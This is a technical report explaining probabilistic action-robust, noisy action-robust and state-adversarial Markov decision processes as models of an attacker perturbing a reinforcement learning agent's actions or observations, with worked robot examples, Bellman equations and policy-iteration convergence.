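# Probabilistic action-robust, noisy action-robust and state-adversarial Markov decision processes as models of an attacker on a single reinforcement learning agent

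## Where an attacker can act on a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Researchers have applied it to video games, robot control and autonomous driving. The standard methods assume that nothing interferes with the agent once it is in use. Robust reinforcement learning drops that assumption, and much of the field represents interference as an attacker who tries to make the agent's reward as low as possible. The agent's reward under the worst interference of a given size is a lower bound on its reward under accidental interference of the same size.

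Three models describe one attacker acting on one reinforcement learning agent. In the probabilistic action-robust Markov decision process (PR-MDP), the attacker sometimes replaces the agent's action with another. In the noisy action-robust version (NR-MDP), it shifts every action. In the state-adversarial version (SA-MDP), it falsifies what the agent observes instead of changing its actions. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defined the two action models, and *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defined the SA-MDP.

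### The loop and its mathematics

At any moment, a delivery robot in a warehouse has a state, which consists of its position, its speed and the load it carries. A position sensor turns that state into an observation. The controller, which is the agent, reads the observation and picks an action, such as a torque for each wheel. The motors carry out the action, and the robot ends up in a next state that depends on the torque, the floor, the load and chance. The agent then receives a reward, a single number that is positive for progress towards the charging dock and negative for hitting a shelf, and the loop repeats.

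The textbook version of this loop assumes that the controller observes the true state and that the motors perform the action it chose. The SA-MDP drops the first assumption, and the PR-MDP and NR-MDP drop the second.

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes the loop mathematically when both equalities hold. It has five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot reached the present state.

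A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a stochastic one draws its action at random with probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$. Both kinds are stationary Markov policies if they use the current state alone and do not change over time. The value of a policy in state $s$ is the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

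$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value.

Nobody computes that infinite sum directly. The Bellman equation breaks it into the reward of one step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. For the best possible policy it reads

$$V^{*}(s)=\max_{a}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{*}(s')\Big]$$

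and for a fixed policy $\pi$ an average over $\pi(a \mid s)$ takes the place of the maximum. Suppose the robot stands one metre from its dock, the dock has a value of 10, each attempt to drive there costs 1, and the wheels grip with probability 0.9 and otherwise spin, so that the robot stays where it is. If driving is the only action, then $V = -1 + 0.9\,(0.9 \times 10 + 0.1\,V)$, which gives a value of about 7.8. In larger problems the same equation serves as an algorithm, value iteration: start from any guess at the values, apply the right-hand side over and over, and the guesses converge.

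An MDP always has an optimal policy that is both stationary and deterministic, which Tessler and colleagues call "quite surprising". This does not hold in every model with an attacker.

### Two ways to add an opponent

The more general model is the two-player zero-sum Markov game. The agent and its opponent both see the state and each pick an action. The two actions together determine the reward and the next state, and one player's gain is the other's loss. With agent policy $\pi$ and opponent policy $\bar\pi$, the agent looks for the policy that maximises the lowest value the opponent can force on it, $\max_{\pi}\min_{\bar\pi}V^{\pi,\bar\pi}(s)$. Under suitable continuity conditions, the order of the max and the min makes no difference, and the pair of policies that attains the common value is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its own policy alone.

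The agent may need to act randomly to get the best worst-case reward. Suppose a robot and an intruder each choose the left or the right aisle, and the robot gets a reward of 1 if they miss each other and 0 if they meet. If the robot's policy is deterministic and the intruder knows it, the intruder can meet the robot every time. If the robot chooses by flipping a fair coin, it gets ½ on average, whatever the intruder does.

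The other way is the robust MDP. Here the opponent chooses the transition probabilities themselves from a given uncertainty set. Suilen, Badings and colleagues, in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, follow the usual convention of calling this opponent "nature". The agent still sees the true state and its chosen action still goes through; what it cannot rely on is the effect of that action. The Bellman equation acquires an inner minimum:

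$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P(\cdot\mid s,a)\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

If the robot's designer knows only that the wheels grip with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, the worst case is 0.6, which lowers the value near the dock from about 7.8 to about 6.9. Some versions, such as the one in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also include the reward function in the uncertainty set. The PR-MDP needs that wider version because replacing an action changes the reward as well as the next state.

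Taking the minimum separately for each state and action is valid only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that nature's choice in one place does not restrict its choice elsewhere. Suilen and colleagues illustrate this with three unknown probabilities, two for actions *a* and *b* in one state and one for an action in another state. If each can lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 regardless of the others, the set is (s,a)-rectangular. If the probability for *b* must be exactly twice the probability for *a*, the actions are linked but the states are still independent, so the set is s-rectangular. If the probability in the other state is also tied to these two, the set is not rectangular.

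For convex sets, finding the worst-case value of a given policy takes polynomial time if the set is (s,a)-rectangular or s-rectangular, and is NP-hard if it is neither. The best policy can be deterministic for (s,a)-rectangular sets, may have to be random for s-rectangular ones, and may have to depend on past states and actions for non-rectangular ones.

Rectangularity can make a model less realistic. A model of a warehouse floor with one unknown coefficient of friction is not rectangular, because the same number governs every tile. A rectangular model lets friction vary separately on each tile, so its worst case can be an unrealistic floor that is slippery exactly where slipping does most damage. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the more general point that how conservative a robust method is, and how realistic its worst case is, depends strongly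 on the shape and rectangularity of the uncertainty set.

What the opponent knows when it chooses also affects the result, even when the uncertainty set is the same. In another example from Suilen and colleagues, the agent picks *a* or *b* and receives either 50 or 100. Nature sets a single number between 0.1 and 0.9, which is both the probability that *a* pays 50 and the probability that *b* pays 100. If nature sees the agent's action first, it can reduce the expected reward to 55. If it has to choose without seeing the action, its best setting is 0.5, which gives an expected reward of 75.

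### Four points of entry

An attacker can interfere with the observation, the action, the transition or the reward. Zhang and colleagues list these four as the elements that can contain uncertainty, and *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) gives the same list as an uncertain variable $U \in \{s,a,R,P\}$.

An attacker who targets the warehouse robot's observations can shift its position reading by two metres, so that the controller brakes too late. This changes the reading but not the robot's actual position. An attacker who targets the action can change the torque command between the controller and the motors. One who targets the transition can pour oil on the floor or add weight to the load, and one who targets the reward can alter the score the robot receives for its actions.

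A trained policy chooses actions based on observations, not the reward, so changing the reward signal after training does not directly affect what the agent does. For this reason, as *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) points out, researchers usually treat reward poisoning as an attack on training, not a weakness at test time. An agent that keeps learning during deployment would still be exposed to it. None of the three models gives the attacker separate control of the reward signal.

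Authors divide the other points differently. Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, sort the defences into transition, disturbance, action and observation designs, where a disturbance is an external force on the system. *Reward-Preserving Attacks* uses only two families, attacks on observations and attacks on dynamics. The boundary between attacks on the observation and attacks on the environment can be unclear, and the useful test is whether the attack changes the true state. Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023), in a survey of security and privacy in reinforcement learning, classify inserting a false car into the scene in front of a self-driving car as an attack on the environment. But if no car is there, only the vehicle's perception of the road has changed, so in MDP terms this is an attack on the observation.

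An attack at one point in the loop affects the other points, since a false observation leads to a different action and then to a different next state. The attacks are still distinct because they leave the agent with different information. A robot whose motors misfire can learn where it really is from its next sensor reading and steer back. If its sensor is corrupted instead, it may have no reliable reading to correct from.

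An attacker can also act at more than one point. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of more than sixty simulated tasks for testing robust agents. The experimenter can combine a disturbance of the observation with one of the environment, and can switch disturbances on and off during a run. Each of the three models in this report allows an attack at only one point.

### The three models on the loop

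In both the PR-MDP and the NR-MDP, the attacker acts between the controller and the motors. The attack share $\alpha$, a number from 0 to 1, sets the attacker's strength. In the PR-MDP, the attacker's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$. In the NR-MDP, the motors always perform a blend of $(1-\alpha)$ times the agent's action plus $\alpha$ times the attacker's. Tessler and colleagues compare the PR-MDP to a sudden push and the NR-MDP to a constant force. They also suggest that a robot heavier than expected behaves somewhat as if an opponent were applying force against its motion, so an attack on the action can model some changes in the physical world. This connection is exact for the PR-MDP, which they show is a special case of the robust MDP with a convex and rectangular set of transition and reward functions.

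The SA-MDP places the attacker between the true state and the agent's input. When the true state is $s$, the attacker shows the agent a state $\nu(s)$ from a permitted perturbation set $B(s)$. The agent acts on $\nu(s)$, but the environment transitions from $s$. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a car that plans its route from faulty GPS coordinates and drives into a wall.

| Model | What the agent observes | What the environment receives |
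|---|---|---|
| PR-MDP | The true state | The attacker's action with probability α, otherwise the agent's |
| NR-MDP | The true state | (1−α) × the agent's action + α × the attacker's |
| SA-MDP | A state from B(s), possibly false | The agent's own action |
| Robust MDP | The true state | The agent's own action, with worst-case effects |

Only the SA-MDP represents false observations. In the two action-robust models, the agent observes the true state however large $\alpha$ is, so a robustness result in either is not evidence that the agent can cope with a compromised sensor.

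In the SA-MDP, a false observation can change the agent's action, but only to one that the agent's own policy would take somewhere in $B(s)$. If the policy takes the same action throughout $B(s)$, the attacker gains nothing there. The PR-MDP attacker can substitute any available action, whatever the agent's policy is, so a false observation is not equivalent to an attack on the action.

Existing models of imperfect observation do not cover the SA-MDP either. The agent in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) also works from unreliable observations, and *Seeing is not Believing* (2023) discusses the two together as problems of noisy state. But observations in a POMDP follow fixed probabilities, whereas the SA-MDP attacker chooses the observation that most harms the agent's policy, so its choice changes with the policy.

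The names of the two action models can mislead. In the PR-MDP, chance decides whether the attacker's action takes effect, while the NR-MDP blends the attacker's action with the agent's at every step, even though "noisy" suggests chance. Lei and colleagues make the understandable mistake of swapping the definitions, attaching the added perturbation to the PR-MDP and the occasional alternative action to the NR-MDP. They also credit the work to "Chen et al.", apparently from the first author's given name, which makes the error harder to trace. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) defines both models correctly.

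Other terms are also confusing. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) uses "probabilistic policy execution uncertainty" as its name for the PR-MDP. The "State-Noisy MDP" of *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations* (2021) has a name similar to the NR-MDP's, but it extends the SA-MDP to include random as well as adversarial errors in the observed state. Zhang and colleagues also use the symbol $\alpha$ for a constant in one of their bounds that is unrelated to the attack share.

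## Attacks that sometimes replace the action

In the PR-MDP, the agent and the attacker each pick an action from the same set $A$ at every step. The environment receives the attacker's action with probability $\alpha$ and the agent's action otherwise.

Tessler and colleagues write this as a joint policy, a mixture of the agent's policy $\pi$ and the attacker's policy $\bar\pi$:

$$\pi^{\text{mix}}_{\alpha}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\bar\pi(a\mid s)$$

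The formula mixes probabilities, so each step uses either the controller's action or the attacker's. Suppose the warehouse robot's controller wants full torque to the left, the attacker wants full torque to the right, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The motors then pull fully left in 90% of such steps and fully right in the other 10%. In the NR-MDP, they would instead apply a torque between the two.

The value of an agent policy is what it earns against the attacker that hurts it most, and the best policy maximises that value:

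$$V^{\pi}_{\alpha}(s)=\min_{\bar\pi}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi^{\text{mix}}_{\alpha}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big],\qquad \pi^{*}_{\alpha}\in\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\alpha}$$

Here $a_t$ is the action that the environment receives. With $\alpha=0$ the model is the ordinary MDP, and with $\alpha=1$ the agent's choices have no effect.

The value for a given attack share is also a guarantee for every smaller share. An attacker with a share of 0.3 can imitate one with a share of 0.1 by copying the agent's own policy two thirds of the times it has control, so the worst case at 0.3 is at least as bad as at 0.1. A designer who is unsure how often control will fail can therefore plan for the highest plausible frequency, although the resulting policy may be more cautious than necessary.

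### What a replaced action represents

A robot can lose control of an action in ways other than the sudden push that Tessler and colleagues describe. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* lists noisy actuators, motors with a limited power range and motors that fail. It also gives a medical example, in which the agent recommends a dose and the patient refuses the drug, forgets it or takes too much. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025), which covers the transfer of policies from simulators to real robots, likewise presents the model as a way to keep performance stable under unexpected disturbances.

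Few of these examples involve anyone malicious. The attacker in the model represents the assumption that lapses, such as a patient forgetting a pill, do as much damage as they can.

Two features of the definition limit what the PR-MDP can represent. The coin flips are independent, so with $\alpha=0.1$ the attacker controls three given consecutive steps with probability 1 in 1,000. To represent a motor that jams and stays jammed, the state would have to record who is in control. The attacker can also choose only from the agent's own actions, so the model can't represent a push harder than the robot's own motors could produce, such as a forklift hitting the robot at speed.

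### The equivalent game and its Bellman equation

Finding the best policy looks like a hard two-player problem, since the attacker's best policy depends on the agent's and the other way round. It turns out to be much easier than a general Markov game. To see why, take the coin flip out of the policy and put it into the environment. If the agent picks $a$ and the attacker picks $b$, the expected reward is

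$$R_{\alpha}(s,a,b)=(1-\alpha)R(s,a)+\alpha R(s,b)$$

The next state depends on the same coin: it comes from $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ with probability $1-\alpha$ and from $P(\cdot\mid s,b)$ with probability $\alpha$.

This is a zero-sum Markov game with the same states and discount factor as the original MDP, and any pair of policies has the same value in both. It helps to have a symbol for the reward of one action plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

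$$Q_V(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

The Bellman operator $T$ of the game takes a guess $V$ at the values and returns a better one. Substituting the game's rewards and transitions gives

$$(TV)(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{\bar\pi}\Big\{(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q_V(s,a)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\bar\pi}\big[Q_V(s,b)\big]\Big\}$$

The agent's policy appears only in the left-hand term and the attacker's only in the right-hand one. Each player can therefore optimise its own term and ignore the other's:

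$$(TV)(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_{a}Q_V(s,a)+\alpha\min_{b}Q_V(s,b)$$

The version of this split in the appendix of Tessler and colleagues leaves out the discount factor $\gamma$ and, inside the minimum, has the symbol for the agent's policy instead of the attacker's. As written, the attacker would be minimising an expression it cannot influence. Both are typos. A later proof in the same appendix uses the correct terms, and *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning* states the equation correctly for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

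Because of the split, neither side needs to randomize. An average of several numbers is never larger than the largest of them, so the agent can put all its probability on one action with the highest $Q_V$ and lose nothing. Likewise, the attacker can put all its probability on one action with the lowest $Q_V$. Both sides therefore have optimal policies that are stationary and deterministic if the action set is compact and rewards and transitions vary continuously with the action. A finite action set meets both conditions.

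It also makes the order of max and min irrelevant. In the game with two aisles, the robot had to flip a coin because its reward depended on whether its choice matched the intruder's. In the PR-MDP, only one of the two actions takes effect at each step, so the reward doesn't depend on a match. The attacker therefore does equally well whether it sees the agent's intended action before choosing its own or has to announce its policy in advance.

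The agent picks the action with the highest $Q_V$, as if that action were certain to go through. $V$ is the only route by which $\alpha$ affects this choice, and it is lower in states where a replaced action would do a lot of harm, so a robust policy protects the agent by avoiding those states. In a task with a single step, the optimal robust policy is the same as the ordinary one for every $\alpha$ below 1.

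### A ledge and a detour

A robot must choose between two routes, a ledge and a detour. The ledge leads to one last step, where the robot gets a reward of 10 for going forward and 0 for going sideways. The detour gives a reward of 8 whatever the robot does on it. All rewards come at the end, and there is no discounting.

On the ledge, the agent chooses to go forward and the attacker chooses to go sideways, so being there is worth $(1-\alpha)\times 10+\alpha\times 0=10(1-\alpha)$. The detour is worth 8, so the agent switches from the ledge to the detour once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.2.

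The attacker may also get to choose the route at the start. At $\alpha=0.3$ the ledge is worth 7 and the detour is worth 8, so the agent picks the detour and the attacker would pick the ledge. The start is therefore worth $0.7\times 8+0.3\times 7=7.7$. Leaving out the attacker's possible choice at the start would give 8, which is too high.

| α | Value on the ledge | Value on the detour | Agent's route | Attacker's route | Value at the start |
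|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | Ledge | No influence | 10 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 8 | Ledge | Detour | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 8 | Either | Either | 8 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 8 | Detour | Ledge | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 | Detour | Ledge | 6.5 |

At $\alpha=0.1$ the attacker would send the robot on the safe route, because the ledge is still better for the robot and the attacker always wants the worse option.

The example also shows how much return an agent gives up to be robust. At $\alpha=0.3$, an agent that chooses the ledge has a worst-case value of 7 at the start, and taking the detour raises this by 0.7. If there is no attacker, the agent collects 8 on the detour instead of the 10 it could have had on the ledge.

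The threshold depends on the assumption that a lapse is as harmful as possible. In *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019) allow for several possible controllers, none of them necessarily hostile, that each take over with a known probability. If the replacement action on the ledge is equally likely to be forward or sideways, the ledge is worth $10-5\alpha$ and stays the better route until $\alpha$ reaches 0.4. An engineer who uses the PR-MDP to model random faults will therefore send the robot on unnecessary detours.

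For a hostile controller, Klima and colleagues arrive at the same weighted sum of a maximum and a minimum. They build it into Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience without knowing the transition probabilities. After a step that earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, their learner moves its estimate for the action it took towards

$$r+\gamma\Big[(1-\alpha)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+\alpha\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

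The learner and the attacker can share one table of estimates, because the attacker's best action is the one with the lowest entry. The learner also never has to experience an attack, because it can estimate the consequences from that entry. This is useful when the attack represents an event such as the failure of a power grid. The paper describes the method as comparable to Gaskett's earlier β-pessimistic Q-learning, so the idea predates the term PR-MDP. The estimates provably converge to the robust values for any fixed $\alpha$, and to the ordinary optimal values if $\alpha$ shrinks to zero.

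In one of their tests, which resemble the ledge, a robot crosses a grid with puddles. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and stepping into a puddle carries a penalty of 100 and sends the robot back to the start. Two cooperating learners steer the robot, one vertically and one horizontally, and an attack hits at most one of them at a time. As the attack probability rises, the learned path moves further from the puddles and becomes longer. Even at a probability of 0.001, the path stays further from the puddles than the one ordinary Q-learning finds, though it is no longer, because the robust learner picks the safest of the equally short paths.

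On a second grid, with a cliff along one side, the advantage over standard methods was small, which the paper attributes to the small number of safe paths with a high return. In another test, learners trained with $\alpha=0.1$ faced attacks at higher and lower rates. The robust learners still beat the standard ones in most cases, which is reassuring for anyone who has to guess $\alpha$. The grids are small, though, and the convergence argument relies on a discount factor below 1, while the experiments use no discounting.

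### A robust MDP with a ready-made uncertainty set

A robust MDP requires the modeller to choose an uncertainty set. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) describes a common method, which estimates the transition probabilities from samples and lets the true ones differ from the estimate by at most a chosen budget. The PR-MDP needs no estimate of this error, because $\alpha$ alone determines the set once the underlying MDP is given.

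To see this, hold the attacker's policy $\bar\pi$ fixed and treat its interference as part of the environment. The agent then faces an ordinary MDP with

$$P^{\bar\pi}_{\alpha}(s'\mid s,a)=(1-\alpha)P(s'\mid s,a)+\alpha\sum_{b}\bar\pi(b\mid s)P(s'\mid s,b)$$

$$R^{\bar\pi}_{\alpha}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)R(s,a)+\alpha\sum_{b}\bar\pi(b\mid s)R(s,b)$$

The uncertainty set consists of one such pair for every possible attacker policy. When nature picks a pair, it picks an attacker, so the best policy for this robust MDP is also the best policy for the PR-MDP.

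The same $\bar\pi$ has to appear in both lines. Tessler and colleagues write the transitions and the rewards as two separate sets, and minimising over each set independently gives a worst case that is too pessimistic. Suppose the attacker can brake, which gives a reward of −5 and leads to a state with value 10, or swerve, which gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state with value 4. Without discounting, braking leaves the agent with 5 and swerving with 4, so the attacker swerves. If the attacker could choose the reward and the transition separately, it would combine the −5 from braking with the state worth 4 from swerving, for a total of −1, which neither action produces. The game defined earlier avoids this problem because one attacker action $b$ determines both the reward and the transition.

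Tessler and colleagues call the PR-MDP's set convex and rectangular. It is convex because averaging two attackers gives another attacker. It is rectangular only in a weaker sense, s-rectangularity. *Data-Driven Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Nonlinear Disturbances* (2024) uses the stricter sense, (s,a)-rectangularity, which the set does not satisfy as it stands because the attacker's policy in a state is the same whichever action the agent picks there. For s-rectangular sets in general, the best policy may have to be random.

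The difference does no harm here. If we enlarge the set so that nature may choose a different replacement for each of the agent's actions, nature still always picks the replacement with the lowest $Q_V$, because that choice never depended on the agent's action. The worst case is therefore the same, and a deterministic policy is still optimal.

The set of mixtures an attacker can produce is closely related to another set common in this literature, the policies within a total variation distance of $\alpha$ from the agent's policy. Every mixture $\pi^{\text{mix}}_{\alpha}$ is within that distance, meaning that no event's probability differs by more than $\alpha$ between the mixture and the agent's policy. The two sets are equal if the agent's policy is deterministic, but the total variation set is larger if the policy is random. For example, if the agent chooses left or right with equal probability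 and $\alpha=0.2$, the attacker can move the probability of left anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, but the total variation limit would allow 0.3 to 0.7.

The set doesn't have to be specified separately, but its shape is fixed. Each member is a mixture of the effects that the robot's own actions can have from the current state. If none of those actions would make the robot skid, the model can't include a skid at any value of $\alpha$. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and regard it as a tradeoff for having only one number to choose.

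### Policy iteration, hard and soft

The simplest way to compute the robust values is value iteration with the split equation. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Tessler and colleagues concentrate on policy iteration, which keeps an explicit policy for each player and improves the two in turns, because the neural-network methods they build on have that structure. Their basic version works as follows.

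1. Start with any attacker policy $\bar\pi_0$.
2. Find the agent's best policy $\pi_k$ against the current attacker $\bar\pi_k$, and the value $V_k$ of the two together.
3. In every state, let the attacker switch to the action with the lowest $Q_{V_k}$. This gives $\bar\pi_{k+1}$.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when nothing changes.

The problem in step 2 is an ordinary MDP, since a fixed attacker is part of the environment. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (2018) had already studied this problem for a different purpose. Learning agents often explore by taking a random action with a small probability, and an agent that accounts for this exploration faces a PR-MDP whose "attacker" is a fixed random policy. For this case, the paper constructs a surrogate MDP that has a deterministic optimal policy.

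Step 3 is easier in a PR-MDP than in a general zero-sum game, where the improving player would have to solve a small max-min problem in each state and might need a random policy. In the PR-MDP, the agent's term does not contain the attacker's action, so a plain minimum is enough. The guarantees also hold if the two players swap roles, with the attacker solving its problem fully and the agent taking one step at a time.

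The soft version changes only step 3. The attacker no longer jumps to the new policy $\bar\pi'$ but moves part of the way, by a step size $\eta$ between 0 and 1:

$$\bar\pi_{k+1}=(1-\eta)\,\bar\pi_k+\eta\,\bar\pi'$$

Tessler and colleagues derive this from gradients. An attacker that lowered the value by following its gradient downhill could end up with probabilities that are negative or do not add up to 1. The Frank-Wolfe method, a standard method for constrained optimisation, avoids this by finding the valid policy that lies furthest in the downhill direction and moving a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards it. That policy is $\bar\pi'$, which picks the action with the lowest $Q_{V_k}$ in every state. With $\eta=1$ the attacker moves all the way to $\bar\pi'$, so the soft version is identical to the hard one.

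Both versions converge to the robust value $V^{*}_{\alpha}$, at a rate that depends on the step size:

$$\lVert V_k-V^{*}_{\alpha}\rVert_{\infty}\le(1-\eta+\gamma\eta)\,\lVert V_{k-1}-V^{*}_{\alpha}\rVert_{\infty}$$

The double bars stand for the largest error in any state. The new part of the attacker's policy, with weight $\eta$, multiplies the error by $\gamma$, and the old part, with weight $1-\eta$, leaves it unchanged. For $\gamma=0.9$, the hard version multiplies the error by 0.9 each round, and the soft version with $\eta=0.5$ multiplies it by $1-0.5+0.45=0.95$. Guaranteeing a tenfold reduction takes 22 rounds in the hard version and 45 in the soft one, and every round includes solving a complete MDP.

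The ledge example with $\alpha=0.3$ illustrates both. The attacker begins with harmless choices, going forward on the ledge and taking the detour at the start.

| Round | Hard: ledge | Hard: start | Soft, η = 0.5: ledge | Soft, η = 0.5: start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.4 | 10 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 8.5 | 8.35 |
| 2 | 7 | 7.7 | 7.75 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.7 | 7.38 | 7.91 |

In the hard version, the attacker learns after round 0 to go sideways on the ledge. That makes the ledge the worse route, so after round 1 the attacker learns to send the robot onto it, and then neither player changes its policy again. The soft attacker goes sideways with probability 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, and the values gradually approach 7 and 7.7.

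The values fall in every round and never drop below the true robust value, as Tessler and colleagues prove for the general case. Stopping early therefore gives a value that is too high, because it measures the agent against the attacker found so far, and a better attacker may exist.

Tessler and colleagues think the slower version is probably less sensitive to errors, because a similar cautious scheme for a single agent is. That matters once neural networks replace exact calculation. They leave the error analysis to future work. An obstacle, they point out, is that a small change in the attacker's policy can change the agent's policy drastically. In the table, for example, the soft attacker's chance of going sideways rises from 0.5 in round 1 to 0.75 in round 2, and the agent abandons the ledge altogether.

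## Attacks that shift every action

In the NR-MDP, the agent picks an action $a$ and the attacker picks an action $b$ from the same set. At every step, the environment receives a blend of the two:

$$u=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,b$$

The reward is $R(s,u)$ and the next state is drawn from $P(\cdot\mid s,u)$. In the earlier example, with $\alpha=0.1$, the motors apply a torque of −0.8 at every step where the controller chooses full torque to the left (−1) and the attacker chooses full torque to the right (1).

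The value of a policy is again its return against the worst-case attacker, where $u$ is the action the environment receives.

The blend has to be an action the robot can perform, so the action set must be convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two actions in it. Torques from −1 to 1 form a convex set, but a choice between the left and right aisles does not, because no action is 90% left and 10% right. The NR-MDP therefore applies to continuous control, while the PR-MDP also works for a finite list of actions.

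The definition allows $b$ to vary between states, so the attacker can pull left in one state and right in the next, although Tessler and colleagues liken this attack to a constant force.

### How far the attacker can push

The attacker shifts the action by $u-a=\alpha(b-a)$, so the largest possible shift depends on the agent's action $a$. If actions lie between −1 and 1 and the agent plays 0.8, the attacker can raise the torque by at most $0.2\alpha$ but lower it by as much as $1.8\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.2$, these limits are 0.04 and 0.36.

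| Agent's action | Possible executed actions | Largest push down | Largest push up |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 to −0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 to 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.4 | 0 |

Each range has a width of $2\alpha$ and is centred on $(1-\alpha)a$ instead of $a$. In effect, the agent loses a share $\alpha$ of its strength and then faces a push of up to $\alpha$ in either direction. It can compensate for the lost strength if it has torque to spare. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it can centre the range on 0.4 by choosing 0.5, but it can't centre the range on anything above 0.8. Once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5, an attacker that knows the agent's action can reverse the direction of any torque.

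*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* uses a symmetric attack instead. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the agent's action, and no component of $\delta$ may be larger than $\epsilon$ in magnitude. With $\epsilon=0.2$, an action of 0.8 can become anything from 0.6 to 1. The range is as wide as in the NR-MDP with $\alpha=0.2$, but the agent's own action is not scaled down. However, an action of 1 could become 1.2, which is more than the motors can deliver, so the experimenter has to decide what happens at the limits. The NR-MDP avoids that problem because a blend never leaves the action set. Results for $\epsilon=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.2$ are therefore not directly comparable.

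As in the PR-MDP, the shared action set limits which physical changes the model can represent. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* that the NR-MDP covers only environmental changes that a change in the action could imitate. A different action can often imitate a heavier load, but not a change in lighting or a force at a point where the robot has no motor.

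### Why the agent may need to act at random

The PR-MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. Tessler and colleagues show that the NR-MDP may not, using an example with one state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. This could represent a robot that blocks an aisle and earns more reward the further it moves aside in either direction.

A deterministic agent does best by playing one of the extreme actions, say 1. The attacker knows this and plays −1, so the executed action is $1-2\alpha$ and the reward is $(1-2\alpha)^2$, or 0.36 at $\alpha=0.2$. When $\alpha \geq 0.5$, the attacker can cancel the movement and the reward is 0.

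Now let the agent play −1 or 1 with equal probability. The attacker knows the probabilities but has to choose $b$ without knowing which of the two came up. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[((1-\alpha)a+\alpha b)^2\big]=(1-\alpha)^2\,\mathbb{E}[a^2]+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,b\,\mathbb{E}[a]+\alpha^2b^2=(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2b^2$$

The middle term vanishes because the average of $a$ is zero. Any push that lowers the reward for a move to the left raises the reward for a move to the right by more, so the attacker's best choice is $b=0$. The agent then gets $(1-\alpha)^2$, or 0.64 at $\alpha=0.2$. It cannot do better, because against $b=0$ the executed action never exceeds 0.8 in size. If the same step repeats forever with $\gamma=0.9$, the totals are 3.6 for the deterministic agent and 6.4 for the random one. The random agent also loses no reward when there is no attacker, because −1 and 1 both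 earn the full reward of 1.

The published proof has $\alpha^2b$ where it should have $\alpha^2b^2$. With the misprint, the attacker would play $b=-1$ and limit the agent to 0.60, which doesn't match the $(1-\alpha)^2$ in the proof's result. The conclusion holds either way, since 0.60 is still more than 0.36.

The order of play also matters if both sides must use deterministic policies. The agent gets 0.36 if it commits first and 0.64 if it responds to the attacker's commitment. If random policies are allowed, the game has a single value whoever commits first, as zero-sum Markov games do under the continuity conditions that Tessler and colleagues assume.

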